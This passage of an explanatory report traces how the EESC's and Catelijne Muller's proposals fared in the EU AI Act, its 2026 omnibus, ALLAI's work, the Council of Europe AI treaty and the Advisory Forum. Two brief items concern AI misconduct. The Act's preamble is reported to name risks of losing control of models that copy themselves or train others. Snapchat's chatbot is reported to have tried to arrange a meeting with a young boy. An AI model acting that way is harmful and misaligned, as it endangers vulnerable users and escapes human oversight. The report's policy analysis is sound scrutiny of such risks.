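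The EESC wanted a redress mechanism for people and organisations harmed by AI. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to a remedy. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III have a right to an explanation from whoever used the system, except for critical infrastructure systems. A rejected job applicant can therefore learn what part the software played, but must rely on other laws to challenge the rejection or claim damages.

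The Commission had promised in its reply to adapt civil liability rules. It proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU did revise its product liability law, which will cover software from 9 December 2026.

### Decisions reserved for humans

The request most important to Muller's original idea was the least successful. The EESC wanted the Act to reserve certain decisions for humans in the courts, policing, social services, healthcare, housing, finance, employment and education. "Not all decisions can be reduced to ones and zeros," Muller said in the EESC press release. She objected that the proposal let AI largely replace human decisions once a system met the requirements.

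The European Commission said such limits normally come from other laws, such as those that allow only a judge to issue a judgment. On employment, it wrote that the Act's provisions "do not prescribe how and whether the technology may be used". This is almost the opposite of Muller's demand that people decide "if, when and how" to use AI.

Article 14 contains a more limited version of human-in-command. The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to disregard or reverse its output. This requirement closely follows the definition of human-in-command in the Ethics Guidelines, though Article 14 doesn't use the term. It was already in the 2021 proposal, so it cannot have come from the EESC's opinion. The Act comes closest to reserving a decision for humans in recital 61, under which final decision-making in the courts "must remain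 a human-driven activity".

With the bans in Article 5, legislators also decided for everyone not to use AI for a short list of practices. In that sense, the EU did what the EESC had asked of it in 2020, but only for those practices. For other uses, a hospital or employer may decide for itself whether to use AI, as long as it obeys the rules.

### Smaller requests

The EESC did rather better on points that attracted less attention:

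- **Elections.** The EESC regretted that the high-risk list left out elections. The adopted list includes AI intended to influence how people vote, which was Muller's concern about Facebook in 2020.
- **Infrastructure.** It wanted telecom and internet infrastructure on the list. The Act added "critical digital infrastructure", but only for safety components.
- **Definition of AI.** It wanted to delete an annex that defined AI by listing techniques. The Commission called the annex necessary, and the adopted Act does without it.
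- **Manipulation.** It wanted the ban on manipulative AI to cover harm to fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ban now covers "significant harm" to people, beyond physical and psychological harm, but does not mention democracy.
- **Workers.** It wanted employers to involve workers and unions in decisions about AI. Under the Act, employers have to inform them before using high-risk AI, but not consult them.
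- **Systems already in use.** It wanted the rules to apply to these too, so that companies would not rush products out early. The Act generally exempts existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly.

### Who else made these demands

In June 2021, three months before the EESC's vote, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion on the proposal. They asked for bans on all social scoring and on recognising people's faces, gait or voices in public spaces, and for third-party assessment of high-risk AI in general. The EESC cites their call in its own opinion and describes its demands on biometrics as broadly in line with theirs. In November 2021, more than a hundred civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, called for wider bans and for rights to redress.

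The Council and the Parliament, which wrote the final law, then took up several of these points. In December 2022 the Council adopted a negotiating position that extended the social scoring ban to private actors and provided for complaints to market surveillance authorities. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban all live biometric identification in public places, and emotion recognition in several settings, including work and education. It also voted for rights to complain and to receive an explanation. The adopted articles look like a compromise between these two positions and can be explained without the EESC's opinion.

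The best case for an earlier EESC influence is emotion recognition at work, which the EESC asked to ban in July 2020, nearly a year before the data protection authorities did. But the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, had already called in 2019 for a ban on using such technology in important decisions about people's lives.

### Does the Act watch for leaps in capability?

In 2017 the EESC asked for monitoring of sudden leaps in AI. The Act's rules on general-purpose models "with systemic risk" provide part of this. They cover models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and whose effects could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A panel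 of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The preamble mentions the risks of losing control of models and of models copying themselves or training other models.

These rules settle who must watch for a leap in AI ability and what follows from one, which the 2017 opinion had left open. But the threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, and a large jump in ability could come from a better method that uses less. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if it becomes aware of the model. A model that its developer never offers in the EU can fall outside the rules. The rules also don't cover the social warning signs on the EESC's list, such as heavy job losses.

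The committee probably had little to do with the resemblance. Muller did not request such rules in her 2021 opinion, and the Council and the Parliament added the chapter after ChatGPT drew attention to large models.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its biggest effect is to delay some of the Act's requirements. Requirements such as human oversight were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

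The original bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The omnibus leaves the ban on social scoring unchanged and adds two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A company breaks them by selling a system intended to make such content, or one that can foreseeably make it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

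The omnibus moves further from the EESC's position on outside checks. Under the new Article 43(3), a manufacturer does not have to choose third-party assessment merely because a product contains high-risk AI. The omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for convenience or efficiency now counts as one only if its failure would endanger health and safety. In 2021 the EESC had wanted the Act to reach beyond safety components, for example to an AI thermostat that regulates a boiler. Article 14 keeps its wording, but the Commission may limit this and other requirements for AI in products where product law gives equal protection.

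Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus from the opposite side. She considers the Act too demanding on high-risk AI and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly delay it. She is partly right, since the core requirements survive, but the delay matters a good deal to someone who wanted outside checks and early protection.

The postponement covers the classification of high-risk AI and the duties that follow from it. Articles 85 and 86 are in another part of the Act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026, so people can already complain about a banned practice. The right to an explanation is less certain because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027.

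## What is ALLAI, and what has it done since 2018?

Four months after the Commission appointed the Expert Group, the group's three Dutch members launched ALLAI, the Alliance for Artificial Intelligence. Muller, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe launched it at the World Summit AI conference in Amsterdam on 11 October 2018. *ALLAI officially launched at WorldSummit AI*, Muller's report of the launch, gives the date as "Thursday October 10th", but that Thursday was the 11th. Muller is ALLAI's president. The organisation has drafted an AI charter for Dutch insurers, run training, joined EU-funded projects, advised on an international AI treaty and campaigned against weakening the AI Act.

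### What ALLAI took from the EESC

A week before the launch, Muller called the human-in-command approach her "mantra" in *Why Entire society needs to be involved in AI* and repeated that people should decide "if, when and how" to use AI. She also mentioned most of the opinion's eleven problem areas, from ethics to superintelligence, and made the same argument that companies cannot deal with them alone. She wanted governments, employers, unions, scientists, consumers, NGOs, schools and hospitals to take part. She wrote that AI concerned both the cancer survivor whose tumour it had found early and the radiologist wondering when the same AI would take her job.

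The EESC already brings many of these groups together, and its members vote on a common text. ALLAI is a foundation under Dutch law with a board and an advisory panel. It can invite unions and companies to a discussion, but it has no mandate to speak for them.

Muller wrote at the launch that ALLAI was already talking to the Commission and others about chapters in all European countries, and in 2019 she still hoped for a global network. ALLAI seems not to have set up any chapters, as its list of news from March 2023 to June 2026 mentions none.

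### Insurers, training and EU projects

ALLAI's most concrete achievement is probably the insurers' charter of 2020. The Dutch Association of Insurers, which represents more than 95% of the country's insurers, engaged ALLAI to turn the Ethics Guidelines into rules for the industry. ALLAI says it designed a method that took existing insurance codes and laws into account, which Muller explained at a round table with insurers, policymakers and civil society organisations. ALLAI then drafted the charter, and the association's general assembly adopted it.

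The result, the Dutch Association of Insurers' *Ethical framework for data-driven applications by insurers* (2021), has 30 standards arranged under the guidelines' seven requirements. Before an insurer uses AI, it must weigh the risks against those of more traditional methods and make a conscious choice. Customers can always request human intervention and an explanation of the result. Insurers may not use an application if they cannot rule out unjustified discrimination.

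The framework has bound all the association's members since January 2021, which makes it stricter than the voluntary guidelines it is based on. Customers can complain to an independent tribunal, a separate foundation carries out audits, and the association can punish insurers that break the rules. But some of the standards require little. Insurers promise only a "well-considered choice" about biometric data and software that reads emotions, whereas a year later the EESC wanted to ban most such uses. Insurers also decide for themselves whether to use AI. The association credits the Expert Group in its brochure and on its website, but doesn't mention ALLAI in either.

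ALLAI began offering training in March 2019 with its Responsible AI Program. In SIDN's *ALLAI makes responsible artificial intelligence the norm*, Muller described its three modules. Staff first discuss the opportunities and problems of AI, then survey where their organisation uses it and assess the legal, ethical and social effects, and finally write a strategy with internal procedures. She reported enquiries from Germany, Italy, Sweden and Norway, though not every organisation was ready for all three modules. In 2024 ALLAI and its partners received EU funding for a course for "digital ethics officers" in public administration and piloted it that summer.

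ALLAI also works in larger EU-funded projects. It is responsible for trustworthy AI in VASCUL-AID, a project on vascular disease that received €6.4 million in 2023, shared among all its partners. It also takes part in EUSAiR, which started in January 2025 and helps set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under the authorities' supervision.

### Money and independence

Muller and her colleagues launched ALLAI with a start-up grant from SIDN Fund, a Dutch fund for internet projects whose theme for 2018 was responsible AI. ALLAI has since received EU project money and commissions such as the insurers' charter, but it is unclear how much each source contributes.

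Outsiders do not seem to have publicly questioned or defended ALLAI's independence. Muller's OECD profile describes the organisation as independent, but such profiles usually rely on information from their subjects. Mieke van Heesewijk of SIDN Fund, which funded ALLAI, said the three founders could play "a key role" in bringing different groups into the debate. There is reason to ask whether ALLAI is independent, because its founders helped write the Ethics Guidelines and then offered organisations help in applying them, and because it lobbies the EU while taking part in EU-funded projects. Neither fact shows that money has changed its positions. Its main positions on the AI Act match what Muller wrote for the EESC, and in 2025 and 2026 it publicly opposed changes that the Commission was considering or had proposed.

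### Muller's study for the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. In 2019 it set up a committee to examine whether AI needed a treaty, and the committee engaged ALLAI as an adviser. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* (Muller, 2020), the resulting study, covered much more than privacy. Muller argued that predictive policing casts suspicion on people because they share an address, income or debts with others, when the law requires reasonable suspicion of the particular person. Workers under constant monitoring may hesitate to join a union. She also found no sound evidence that software can read people's feelings from their faces or voices.

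Her proposals came in two stages. Governments should start by making existing human rights work for AI:

- They should oblige organisations to disclose their use of AI that can affect human rights, with a registry that gives each application's risk class.
- Developers and users should have to assess a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- Rules for public procurement should require fairness, accountability and transparency.
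- Private companies should have a legal duty to respect human rights and give people access to justice.

Where this was not enough, Muller wanted society to ask whether it should accept a given AI system or use at all, and on what terms. She called this "question zero". The answer could be a ban, a moratorium, democratic oversight or a new human right, such as a right to human agency and oversight over AI. Her candidates for "red lines" included mass surveillance, social scoring, deepfakes and indiscriminate facial recognition.

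Question zero turns the "if" in human-in-command into a decision that a government could take. The study mentions human-in-command only as one of the three kinds of oversight in the Ethics Guidelines. But Muller did not settle who should ask question zero, or what would oblige them to. Her red lines are also weaker than they sound, since they could mean strict conditions, and they allowed exceptions for national security and medicine. She did not explain one of them, "human-AI interfaces", which could cover any chatbot.

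### ALLAI in the treaty talks

According to ALLAI, the member states' delegations unanimously accepted it as one of 26 observers in 2020. It kept this status when a new committee began work on the treaty in 2022. At a meeting in 2023, Muller told the delegates that "society is not a lab" and proposed three principles in response to the new language models: non-manipulation by AI, human agency over AI, and non-experimentation. As an example, she said that Snapchat's chatbot My AI had tried to arrange a meeting with a young boy at Amsterdam Central Station. Snapchat replied that it had fixed the problem and now warned users that the chatbot was experimental.

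The Council of Europe adopted the treaty in May 2024. The right-hand column below draws mainly on Hoxtell's (2025) study of the negotiations in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*.

| Muller's proposal | Adopted treaty |
|---|---|
| Assessment of effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (2020) | Required by Article 16 |
| Red lines for certain uses (2020) | No list of bans, but authorities should be able to impose bans or moratoria |
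| Right to an explanation, and redress (2020) | People whose rights AI significantly affects must have access to information and a way to challenge decisions |
| Human rights duties for private companies (2020) | Each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, unless they act for public authorities |
| Human agency over AI (2023) | Principles of individual autonomy and of oversight |
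| Non-manipulation (2023) | No separate principle |
| Non-experimentation (2023) | No separate principle; the nearest are "reliability" and "safe innovation" |

Muller's 2020 study fared better than her 2023 speech. She wrote it at the committee's request, while the committee was still deciding what a treaty should contain. By 2023 governments were negotiating among themselves. Hoxtell found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, while civil society and companies could not join the drafting group. They could comment on drafts but had little time, and because the group's papers were secret, it was harder for them to consult their own members and supporters. Civil society still secured a few gains, including, according to Hoxtell, the impact assessments. Muller may have helped secure these, though other organisations pressed for them too.

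Civil society's main defeat was over how far the rules would cover companies. The United States would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI and for companies working on behalf of public bodies, and the other governments gave way to get its signature.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By October 2026 only the EU, which is not a member, had ratified it, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so in the EU the protection Muller wanted depends largely on that law.

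### Campaigns over the AI Act

ALLAI commented on at least two drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that helps the makers of large models comply with the AI Act. In June 2025, shortly before the final version was due, Muller signed a letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to resist pressure to weaken the code. The more than 40 signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, they argued that several large developers had cut back on transparency and safety testing while their models became more capable and riskier. They also objected that the March draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights.

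Muller gave her own reasons in ALLAI's *Open Letter* post about the campaign. She said that AI had always been subject to law, since discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program does it, and that the EU had made the rules more specific because some companies had ignored them for years. She called the claim that regulation stifles innovation very weak, because a true innovator "designs a car with brakes".

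That is a good answer to people who want no rules, but many critics had a narrower complaint. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve digital industry associations called the third draft "encouraging" but still too heavy on reporting. Business leaders quoted by Out-Law News asked for a two-year "clock-stop", partly because the duties for large models were about to start and the code explaining them had not appeared. The Commission received the final code in July 2025, and the duties began on 2 August as planned.

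In March 2026 ALLAI signed a letter on the AI omnibus with the testing organisations TÜV and DEKRA, AlgorithmWatch and others. They opposed a plan to stop applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly to products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The EU would instead have to write AI rules into the separate law for each kind of product, with no deadline for doing so, according to ALLAI's *Open Letter* post on the omnibus. The signatories expected this to leave gaps in protection and create a patchwork of rules that would also hurt companies. They wanted simplification to come from clearer guidelines instead.

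TÜV and DEKRA earn money by testing products, so they have a commercial interest in strong rules. That does not explain the support of AlgorithmWatch, or of the consumers, doctors and hospitals behind BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), who also opposed narrowing the Act's scope. On the other side, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) argued that Europe could not afford unnecessary burdens while trying to strengthen its industry. It put the cost of complying with regulation at up to €500 billion a year across the EU. That figure covers regulation in general, so it is little guide to what the AI Act costs a maker of lifts or toys.

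After negotiators finished the omnibus, Muller called this "the worst time to loosen the reins" in an ALLAI press release (2026). She argued that language models and AI agents were raising problems that the Act could address if the authorities enforced it well. She is right that the delay leaves people with less protection while AI advances quickly. But the duties for makers of general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Her warning therefore applies best to the use of these models in areas such as recruitment, where the high-risk rules will now start sixteen months late.

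### The Advisory Forum

The same press release announced Muller's appointment to the AI Act's Advisory Forum. The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, on how to apply the Act. It writes opinions and recommendations when either asks. The Commission must also consult it when requesting technical standards, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains. This may be the Forum's most important role, because late standards were one reason for the omnibus delay.

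The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society, for two-year terms, renewable once. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do three standards organisations. Muller said the Forum would continue the EU's practice of involving many disciplines and interests, but she has less room to shape its texts than she had as one of 52 experts in 2018.

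The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which also has a member in the Forum, counted 36 members from non-profit organisations, about a fifth of the total. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL questions whether this meets the Act's requirement for balance. The share is still larger than civil society had in the Expert Group. ECNL also criticised the Commission for taking nine months to choose the members after applications closed. By then the negotiations on the omnibus were over, so the Forum could not advise on them.

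It is unclear whether Muller is still a member of the EESC. Her undated OECD profile describes her as the EESC's AI rapporteur, but in June 2026 she spoke of that role as the start of her work on AI.

The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. On 7 July it still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs, and it does not appear to have published an opinion since.
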